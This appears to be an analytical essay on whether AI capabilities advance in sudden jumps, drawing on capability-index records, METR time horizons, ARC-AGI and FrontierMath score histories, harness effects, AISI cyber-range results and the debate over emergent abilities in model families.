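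All of these figures are far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Even at the slow rate of 3 points a year, o1-mini would have needed a score of about 161 to reach it, and no model scored that high until April 2026.

The o1 step in December 2024 was 1.7 years ahead of the trend when measured against the oldest rate of progress, and two months ahead when measured against the newest. No later step in the table stands out as much. Measured against a rate of 14 points a year, the largest departure from the trend since then is OpenAI's o3, which was about seven weeks ahead and came out sixteen days after the previous record.

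### Records since September 2026

Later scores may include a larger step than any of the seventeen. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both ordinary steps of around 2 points. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, 8 points above Astra and about two months after Astra's launch. At 14 points a year, that lead would put Fable 5.2 four or five months ahead of trend.

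It is too early to add this step to the count. Another model may have held the record in between, which would split the 8 points into two steps. The two scores may also come from different versions of the method, since *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new way of estimating the index and its uncertainty. A clean comparison needs both models in one fit. For a record in the second week of November, the September trend predicted about 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. If the two scales match, the score of 174 is at the top of that interval.

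### Steps within one developer's line

The record series mixes several companies, and this makes the steps smaller. When one developer is between releases, another often raises the record. But a company that schedules safety tests cares about the distance between its own models. The same Epoch AI table gives these scores for Anthropic's Opus models from May 2025 to July 2026:

| Claude Opus version | 4 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
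|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 143.02 | 144.44 | 149.97 | 154.98 | 155.93 | 157.73 | 161.59 |
| Step | – | 1.42 | 5.53 | 5.01 | 0.95 | 1.80 | 3.86 |

Two of the six steps, those to Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, exceed 5 points, and the median is 2.8. They are the only steps where the neighbouring 90% intervals don't overlap. Neither is far ahead of the trend of 14 points a year. Opus 4.5 came out 111 days after its predecessor, and the trend predicts a gain of 4.3 points over that time, so it was only about a month ahead. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after its predecessor and was about two months ahead.

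Opus 4.6 does not appear in the record series because GPT-5.2 Pro had already scored 155.07, so the series leaves out a 5-point step within one company. The steps between OpenAI's main models over a similar period were more even. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5, and no step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol was larger than 3.7 points.

Version numbers are a poor guide to the size of the steps between successive frontier models. Claude Opus 4 gained 16.5 points over Claude 3 Opus, but it came fifteen months later, and Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models had made most of that gain in between. The 24-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took ten steps on the record series.

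### A jump or a faster trend?

The large steps of late 2024 might be a jump, the start of a change in slope, or both. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. The curves were a single straight line, a line that could bend once, five smooth curves that steepen steadily, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allows a sudden rise as well as a change in slope.

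To mimic forecasting, the researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error over the following six months, then added one observation and repeated the process. Across the first three measures, the pair of lines predicted best. That pair implies a one-off rise when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. On each of these measures alone, however, several of the steeper curves did about as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for a sudden rise.

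A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and the researchers suggest that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily reward correct ones during training, so progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

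The fitted lines of September 2026 give an estimate of 4.7 points for the one-off rise, which is the gap between the reasoning and non-reasoning lines on the day o1-preview and o1-mini came out. That equals about nine months of progress at the old slope. The estimate is smaller than the 6.6-point step partly because the step includes twelve weeks of ordinary progress, and partly because Claude 3.5 Sonnet happened to be about a point below its own line.

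An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change differently. It fitted two lines that had to meet, and found that progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which excludes that model's release in September 2024. Requiring the lines to meet probably explains the earlier date. Such a fit can't contain a jump, so it represents a sudden rise as a period of fast growth that starts before the rise.

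Nobody could have been sure of the change at the time. Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on simulated data in which the speed of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two or three months. But on data with no change, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

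### Steps in time horizon

The other long series comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR usually reports time horizons at a 50% success rate.

The record time horizon rose from 5.4 minutes (GPT-4) to 289 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) on METR's original set of tasks, according to METR figures reproduced by Epoch AI. That is 5.8 doublings in twelve steps. The median step was 0.4 doublings, an increase of about a third. The largest was 1.1 doublings, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the record from 8.6 to 18.7 minutes in June 2024. That step came seven and a half months after the previous record, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months, so it was almost exactly in line with the trend.

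The step from a version of GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4 in 2023 was much larger. The horizon grew from about nine seconds to over five minutes, or 5.2 doublings. This took almost three years, which again works out to one doubling every six or seven months. The data contain no record-setting model in between, so they don't show whether the gain was gradual.

The September 2024 step was the largest on the ECI but among the smallest in METR's time-horizon series. METR tested o1-preview, which scored 5.8 ECI points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Epoch AI, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched, but the horizon rose only from 18.7 to 22.2 minutes, a quarter of a doubling. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and the first reasoning models may have improved more at mathematics and exam-style questions.

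Individual models' time horizons are even less certain than their ECI scores. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes, a range of 3.5 doublings. METR has since moved to a larger set of tasks, and in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) it corrected an error that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered some by up to 20%, or 0.3 doublings, which is most of a median step.

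After these changes, METR put the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719, according to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. That is a step of 1.3 doublings in ten weeks. At an 80% success rate, the step is only about half a doubling. Better results can also lower the estimate. In the essay's example, editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed reduces its horizon by about 25%. This happens because METR fits one curve to both short and long tasks, and better results on the short ones make that curve steeper, so it drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

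The series is also nearing the limit of what its tasks can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks. Opus 4.6 was already within 0.4 doublings of that limit. METR could probably tell that a much better model was beyond 16 hours, but not whether it had advanced by one doubling or four.

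### Does the scale mean anything?

A step of 6 points is three times as large as a step of 2 only if a point means the same everywhere on the scale. The Forum essay argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the distance from 85 to 100 equals the distance from 115 to 130 only because psychologists defined the scale that way. On the ECI, the choice of the S-shaped function σ determines how much capability separates a score of 27% from one of 50%. Other S-shaped functions would fit the data about as well but give different distances.

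Whether progress looks sudden can depend on the unit of measurement. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 426 minutes, more than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it is a large step, but one of many. Epoch AI says its own scale is linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, but accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the score.

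According to the essay, a different function would leave the overall picture of progress much the same and would mainly change small details, such as the gap between o3 and o3-pro. But a count of jumps depends on the gaps between neighbouring models, and a 0.5-point step could easily become a 1-point step under another function. The two steps of late 2024 seem less likely to shrink to an ordinary size, because the non-reasoning models moved through much of the same range in steps of less than 3 points.

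Changes in the benchmarks are a bigger problem. Around 2024, researchers introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where reasoning models are strongest. The essay estimates that the newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 to 2 times as sharply as the older ones. If this doubled the measured gains, the 14 points a year since September 2024 would be equivalent to 7 on the old scale, hardly faster than the earlier 6. Time horizons might not provide independent confirmation, because METR's task set also moves from short, simple tasks to longer ones that probably separate models more sharply. WeirdML has no such shift, and it shows no acceleration. The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive, and WeirdML's progress may also look steady because developers haven't trained for its conditions.

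The measured step between two models can depend on which tests an index includes. GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one version of the Artificial Analysis (2026) Intelligence Index, but the two models had the same score in figures that the software developer Simon Willison quoted from an earlier version. A higher average can also hide a lower score in one area. Lee puts Astra 2 points above Claude Fable 5.1 on the general ECI but 3 points below it on software engineering.

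The index does predict results outside itself. Ho and colleagues used part of METR's data to fit a relationship between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, which then explained 85% of the variation among the remaining models. This supports the broad trend more than any particular step, as o1-preview shows.

The order in which models overtook one another is more reliable than the size of the steps between them. Stretching or squeezing the scale would change every step size in the table, but not the date on which one model passed another. It therefore wouldn't change the estimate that o1-mini was five and a half months ahead of non-reasoning models, or how long each model led, though a different mix of benchmarks could change both. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led for about a year, o1 for just over three months, and the median model for about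 seven weeks. By that measure GPT-4 was the clearest outlier of the period, and a count of steps that begins with GPT-4 leaves out the step up to GPT-4 itself.

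## How suddenly do scores on single benchmarks rise?

The score on a single benchmark can rise much faster than an index that combines many benchmarks. From June to September 2026, the record on one such index, the ECI, rose by 3 or 4 points, which is about its usual pace. Over the same three months, the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, rose from under 2% to 63%.

The table follows three benchmarks that were very hard for models at first. In ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change and has to work out the rule. ARC-AGI-3 puts the model in a small turn-based game without telling it the rules or the goal. Tier 4 of FrontierMath has 50 exceptionally hard mathematics problems.

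Most of the scores since June 2026 on the two ARC-AGI tests come from *Results*, a list published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, but the FrontierMath launch score comes from a Manifold forecasting question, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the June 2026 score comes from Digital Applied (2026). The last score is the developer's own figure, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information the model retains from one move to the next.

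| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | |
| | Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | |
| | Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | |
| | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | |
| | Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mar 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard harness; 0.25% before a revision in April |
| | May–Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard harness, new prompt |
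| | 9 Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard harness |
| | 24 Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard harness |
| | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |
| | Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Jul 2025 | o4-mini | 6.25% | Version 1 |
| | Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Version 1 |
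| | Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Version 1, ten times the token budget |
| | Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Version 1, two problems fixed |
| | Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | about 88% | Version 2 |
| | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | Version 2 |

Some record-holders are missing from the ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath rows, so a large step between neighbouring rows may combine several smaller ones. The ARC-AGI-2 rows also start eight months after the benchmark came out. ARC Prize also holds a yearly contest on ARC-AGI-2, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. Someone who followed only the contest would have seen a single step of 67 points.

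The largest step in the FrontierMath rows, from 38% to 88%, is partly due to a change in the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected 12 problems and removed 7. Before the change, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 private problems that Epoch AI used for scoring. If it had failed all 19 faulty problems and could solve all 12 corrected ones, its score would have risen from 38% to 73% (30 out of 41) without any change in the model. That is the largest possible effect of the correction, and the real effect was probably smaller. Digital Applied reports that scores rose across the board on the new version, while the ranking of models stayed similar.

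The smaller FrontierMath steps are also hard to interpret because each problem is worth 2 percentage points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. Gemini 3 Pro's 19% counts three problems as failures because of connection errors, so its score could have been as high as 25%.

### ARC-AGI-3 in points and in logits

The ARC-AGI-3 record rose by 29.7 points from launch to Claude Opus 5, and by 32.5 points from Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra under the same harness. In points, the two gains are about equal. The logits are very different:

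logit(0.0050) = −5.3, logit(0.3016) = −0.8, logit(0.627) = 0.5

The first gain is 4.5 logits, which multiplies the odds by 86, and the second is 1.4 logits, which multiplies them by about 4. The first gain looks like one enormous jump only if we leave out the two models that held the record in between.

| Record-holder | Score | Step in points | Step in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – | – |
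| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 22.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 32.5 | 1.4 |

Each step is bigger than the last in points, but the steps are roughly equal in logits. They were less evenly spaced in time. From March to September the record rose by about 1.1 logits a month. GPT-5.6 Sol was about a month behind that pace, and Opus 5 brought the record back to it fifteen days later.

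OpenAI's models show the same contrast between percentage points and logits. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. The score rose by 7 points with GPT-5.6 Sol and another 55 with Astra, but each gain was 3.0 logits. Scores for Anthropic's Opus models changed less regularly, falling 1.0 logit between versions 4.6 and 4.7, then rising 2.1 and 3.3 logits in the next two steps.

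Near 0%, small changes in a score produce large changes in logits. A revised version of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.25% to 0.50%, which added 0.7 logits. A more lenient human baseline may explain the increase. At launch the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, but ARC Prize now describes it as the median player. ARC Prize also changed its prompt when it tested Opus 4.8 and did not retest six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Some of the difference between Opus 4.8 and those models may therefore come from the new prompt.

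The ARC-AGI-3 score is also not a share of tasks solved. For each level that a model completes, it earns

(human actions / model actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. This rule can make steady improvement look explosive. If a model completed every level and each new version halved the number of actions, from sixteen times the human number down to the human number, the scores would be 0.4%, 1.6%, 6%, 25% and 100%.

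Those numbers are close to the actual record, but probably by coincidence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a more binary pattern, in which a frontier model that has understood a game generally finishes it about as efficiently as a person, so most of the rise must have come from games that models had previously failed to understand.

### Why steady progress produces a steep rise

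The table shows how scores would rise on two hypothetical benchmarks if ability increased by exactly one unit with each release. In this example, a model solves every task below its own level of ability, so its score is the share of tasks below that level. Task difficulty follows a bell curve with the same average on both benchmarks, but the standard deviation is 2 units on the first and half a unit on the second.

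| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spread tasks | 4% | 11% | 23% | 40% | 60% | 77% | 89% | 96% |
| Tasks of similar difficulty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both rows form an S-curve. The score climbs fastest in the middle and flattens at the ends because few tasks are very easy or very hard. The second benchmark's tasks are close together in difficulty, so one ordinary release takes the score from 16% to 84%. The function behind the ECI has the same shape, and under it a small improvement adds about 25 times as many points to a score of 50% as to a score of 1%.

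The games in ARC-AGI-3 may be bunched closely in difficulty. They share one format, and ARC Prize adjusted their difficulty by testing them on members of the public, who together could solve every game. A model that learns how to explore one unfamiliar game can probably explore many of the others. FrontierMath covers most branches of modern mathematics, so one new skill should let a model solve fewer of its problems. Scores on FrontierMath took more than a year to rise.

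Models can also be inconsistent, which the imaginary benchmark leaves out. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times and added the results of other models. Together, the models solved 57% of the problems at least once. If a model solves some problems only occasionally, its score may rise a lot as it becomes more reliable, even if it can't solve any problems it couldn't solve before.

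A steep rise could therefore reflect either steady progress or a real jump in ability. We still can't tell which it is when several benchmarks saturate in quick succession. Ho and colleagues point out that we usually don't know how steep each benchmark's curve is, or how difficult it is compared with the others.

One way to check a jump is to compare the same models on other benchmarks. Opus 5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 but slightly lower on ARC-AGI-2, with 90.4% against 92.5%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5's lead was much smaller on a private puzzle benchmark, and that the ARC-AGI-3 format was public before Anthropic trained the model. ARC Prize considers Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities", but Astra's score under the Standard harness doesn't show that by itself, since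 a step of 1.4 logits was typical for the benchmark.

### What a change of harness can do

ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the same day in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that earlier work isn't lost.

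The two headline scores use different amounts of reasoning. With both runs at the maximum reasoning setting, the score rises from 62.7% to 98.6%, or 3.7 logits, which is more than twice the largest step between record-holders. The reasoning setting also mattered less under the Provider Adapter, where the lowest score was 96.7%, with reasoning effort set to "none". Scores under the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

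*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had reported a similar effect five weeks earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness had also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems added 1.4 logits, as much as the step from Opus 5 to Astra.

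OpenAI had an interest in this result, but François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, agrees that general-purpose settings are fair if they are available to all users and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. In an experiment that shows why, Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

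Comparing scores from different harnesses can make a step look far larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news stories, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. That gap is 9.4 logits, but it is 3.0 logits when both models use the Standard harness.

The harness effect is a concern for safety testing. Astra's weights were the same in both tests, so a developer that schedules its tests by training compute would have had no reason to test again when someone improved the harness.

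### Tasks that need a long chain of successes

Some tests give full credit only if a model gets every step right. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has one called "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. A model has to complete 32 steps to take over the network. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours.

If a model succeeds at each step with probability s, and the steps are independent, it completes k steps in a row with probability s^k. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives the same formula for answers that count as correct only if all their parts are correct. With 32 steps, small improvements in reliability have a large effect:

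| Success at each step | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at all 32 | 3% | 19% | 52% | 72% |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10. Under the formula, that improvement would require the model's success rate at each step to rise only from 96.3% to 98.4%.

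Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was better. If both checkpoints had the same chance of success, their completion counts would differ by at least three about 26% of the time. AISI's count for a single model, GPT-5.5, also changed, from 2 completions out of 10 in its first report to 3 out of 10 later. Results on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", give some further evidence of improvement. The earlier Mythos checkpoint could not complete it, and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

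AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that notable jumps don't always require a new release. This is one of the few public comparisons between checkpoints of a frontier model, but AISI does not say how much training separated them, so we can't calculate a rate per unit of training.

The formula is also too simple, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry one that fails. A single very hard step can keep the completion rate at zero while a model improves at all the others, and the rate may then rise sharply once the model gets past it. Completion also depends on the token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and expects a larger budget to produce better results.

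### Which benchmarks people build and notice

These three histories overstate how often benchmark scores in general rise suddenly, because researchers tend to build new benchmarks around things that models can't yet do. ARC Prize, for example, designs its tests to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and makes a new one as models improve. Scores on a benchmark like this start at the bottom of an S-curve, before the steep part. If models had scored 60% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch, their scores could never have risen by 60 points. The three histories are still a reasonable guide to how a new and very difficult benchmark will behave.

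Rises that add few percentage points are also easy to overlook. Between July and September 2026, xAI's Grok models went from 0.32% to 2.11% to 10.05% on ARC-AGI-3. They gained fewer than 10 points in total, but the steps were 1.9 and 1.6 logits, as large as those of the record-holders. Plenty of other new models hardly improved, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, which scored 0.42% in October.

Scores on the first ARC-AGI benchmark rose sharply after years of little change. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Chollet says that scores took four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, and then OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024. He called it a "step-function increase". The rise from GPT-4o to o3 was 4.1 logits in seven months, though this comparison skips the o1 models that OpenAI released in between, and o3 had trained on the benchmark's public examples. A list of jumps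 would include December 2024, but an estimate of how often jumps happen should also count the four years of slow progress before it, which are much easier to forget.

A fair count would start from a list of benchmarks chosen without looking at their histories, and apply the same definition of a jump to each. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this. The closest is *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), which examines how many benchmarks have become so easy that they no longer separate the best models. It uses snapshots of leaderboards, which can show that scores are near the maximum but not how quickly they got there. The paper also warns that its sample may contain too many popular benchmarks and recommends that later studies track leaderboards continuously.

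Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed the literature on jumps. It found several reports of large jumps on particular tasks, but concluded that very large ones seem rare when researchers measure at closely spaced amounts of training compute. It also found that general capabilities tend not to jump, which matches the difference between ARC-AGI-3 and the ECI in 2026. The review came out before any of the scores in the first table, and it doesn't estimate how often jumps occur.

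## How often do skills appear suddenly as models grow?

Successive frontier models usually differ in size, training data and methods all at once, so model families allow a cleaner comparison of sizes. The developer trains several models of different sizes in much the same way, and researchers give them all the same tasks. Size usually means the number of parameters, or individual weights, and larger models in a family nearly always use more training compute.

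In 2022 researchers drew attention to tasks on which the small models in a family did no better than guessing and the largest did much better. These skills became known as emergent abilities. If they are common, developers can't rely on tests of small models to predict what a large one can do.

### BIG-bench and the first counts

Much of the evidence came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tasks that range from arithmetic to identifying films from emojis. Its creators described each task's curve with two numbers. Linearity is high when scores rise steadily with model size, and breakthroughness is high when they rise suddenly. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give the formulas, which in words are:

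linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

The steps here run from each model to the next larger one. I is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the smaller of those two models has the higher score. A single huge step has a large effect on the mean and almost none on the median, so it lowers linearity and raises breakthroughness. Three invented tasks, each with eight models, show how this works:

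| Scores from smallest to largest model | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 7 | 7 |
| 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 80 | 2.9 | 70 |
| 10, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3, 10.4, 10.5, 10.6, 17 | 2.9 | 70 |

A final step of 64 points can get the same breakthroughness score as one of 6.4 points, because the formula measures the total rise relative to the typical step, not in absolute terms. It also doesn't account for how far apart the models are in size, so skipping model sizes can inflate a step just as skipping tests can.

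Breakthroughness ranks tasks by the shape of their curves, so the share of tasks with a "high" value depends on where someone draws the line. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the tasks by hand instead. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In practice this meant scores near chance up to some size and well above chance beyond it, and two of the authors had to agree on every task they labelled emergent. They considered OpenAI's GPT-3 family and two from Google, LaMDA and PaLM. Their lists of tasks give these totals:

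| Pattern | Tasks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth improvement | 58 | 28% |
| Emergent, first seen in GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 12% |
| Emergent, first seen in PaLM | 42 | 20% |
| No model better than chance | 45 | 21% |
| Other | 40 | 19% |

Sixty-seven tasks (32%) were emergent, slightly more than the number that improved smoothly. The "other" group is mostly tasks on which models beat chance but size made no clear difference, plus five on which larger models did worse. Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. A high share of the analogy and social reasoning tasks were, but only a fairly low share of the mathematics tasks, which surprised them because some of the earliest examples of emergence had come from arithmetic.

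### How far apart were the models?

Wei and colleagues also collected emergent abilities from other papers. The table below lists six of them, with the training compute at which each appeared. The last column compares the model that first showed the ability with the next smaller one in its family, using the compute figures in the paper's appendix. Gopher and Chinchilla are two model families from DeepMind.

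| Ability | First model to show it | Training compute (operations) | Compute compared with next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 13B | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.9 times |
| Benefiting from written-out reasoning on maths problems | LaMDA 68B | 1.3 × 10²³ | 5 times |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 14 times |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher 280B | 5.0 × 10²³ | 43 times |
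| Answering exam questions on 30 subjects (part of MMLU) | Chinchilla 70B | 5.0 × 10²³ | 66 times |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM 540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9 times |

Some of these gaps are very large. Chinchilla's two largest models are six doublings of compute apart, with no model in between to show whether scores on the exam questions rose gradually or abruptly. The best evidence for a sharp rise is from 3-digit arithmetic, where the gap is only about one doubling. But arithmetic is also the task for which critics later had the best alternative explanation.

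The size at which a skill appears varies between model families. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model did better than chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored near chance, although it was smaller than both and used less compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may be responsible. One group found that fine-tuning a model on written instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters or more, but another soon found that it also helped an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. A skill that emerges at a certain size in one family may therefore not need a model that large.

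### The argument that emergence is a mirage

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these sudden rises come from the way researchers score the answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and a task gives credit only if all L tokens in the answer are right. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer follows the same formula as AISI's 32-step cyberattack:

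p^L

For an answer of ten tokens it gives:

| Chance that each token is right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten are right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

When a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 70%, its score hardly moves. Going from 70% to 90% adds 32 points to the score. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout, and the rise in the chance per token also looks fairly even in logits.

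Small tests also make skills seem to appear more suddenly. A model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, which would make it look on a graph as if it had no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how it is measured. They had four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only exactly correct answers earned credit, the ability to solve problems with longer answers seemed to appear suddenly as the models grew. The researchers then rescored the same answers by the number of edits needed to correct them, and performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

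"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines which scoring methods produced the claims of emergence, because the models' answers were unavailable for most other families. BIG-bench uses 39 preferred metrics, and abilities labelled by hand as emergent appeared under only four of them. Two of those four accounted for over 92% of the claims. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option.

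The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics. If nearly all of them do, nearly all emergent tasks will too. The figure also covers only the metrics people used when they claimed emergence, so it doesn't show which abilities would still look emergent under other metrics. Zhao and colleagues therefore can't use it to conclude that the remaining 8% are still emergent under better metrics.

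Schaeffer and colleagues ran a direct test on LaMDA, whose outputs were available. They took multiple-choice tasks on which it had seemed to show emergent abilities, and the sudden rises disappeared when they rescored its answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer. A model that raises its probability for the correct option from 10% to 20% gets a better Brier score even if it still gives a wrong option a higher probability.

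Finally, the researchers created emergent abilities on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and rebuilt small photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that recognise handwritten characters produced a similar result when the researchers gave credit only for classifying several in a row correctly.

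The paper also warns that some skills would look emergent by luck alone, because there are so many places to look for a sudden rise. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, there are some 88,000 combinations, though the paper puts the number at around a million.

### What the argument leaves untouched

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo softened their claim between the preprint and the conference version of their paper. The preprint calls the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but the conference version says it is possibly responsible for some claimed ones. Both versions say that language models may still have real emergent abilities. The conference version adds that people might judge a model by whether it passes a threshold, in which case a sudden rise would match their experience.

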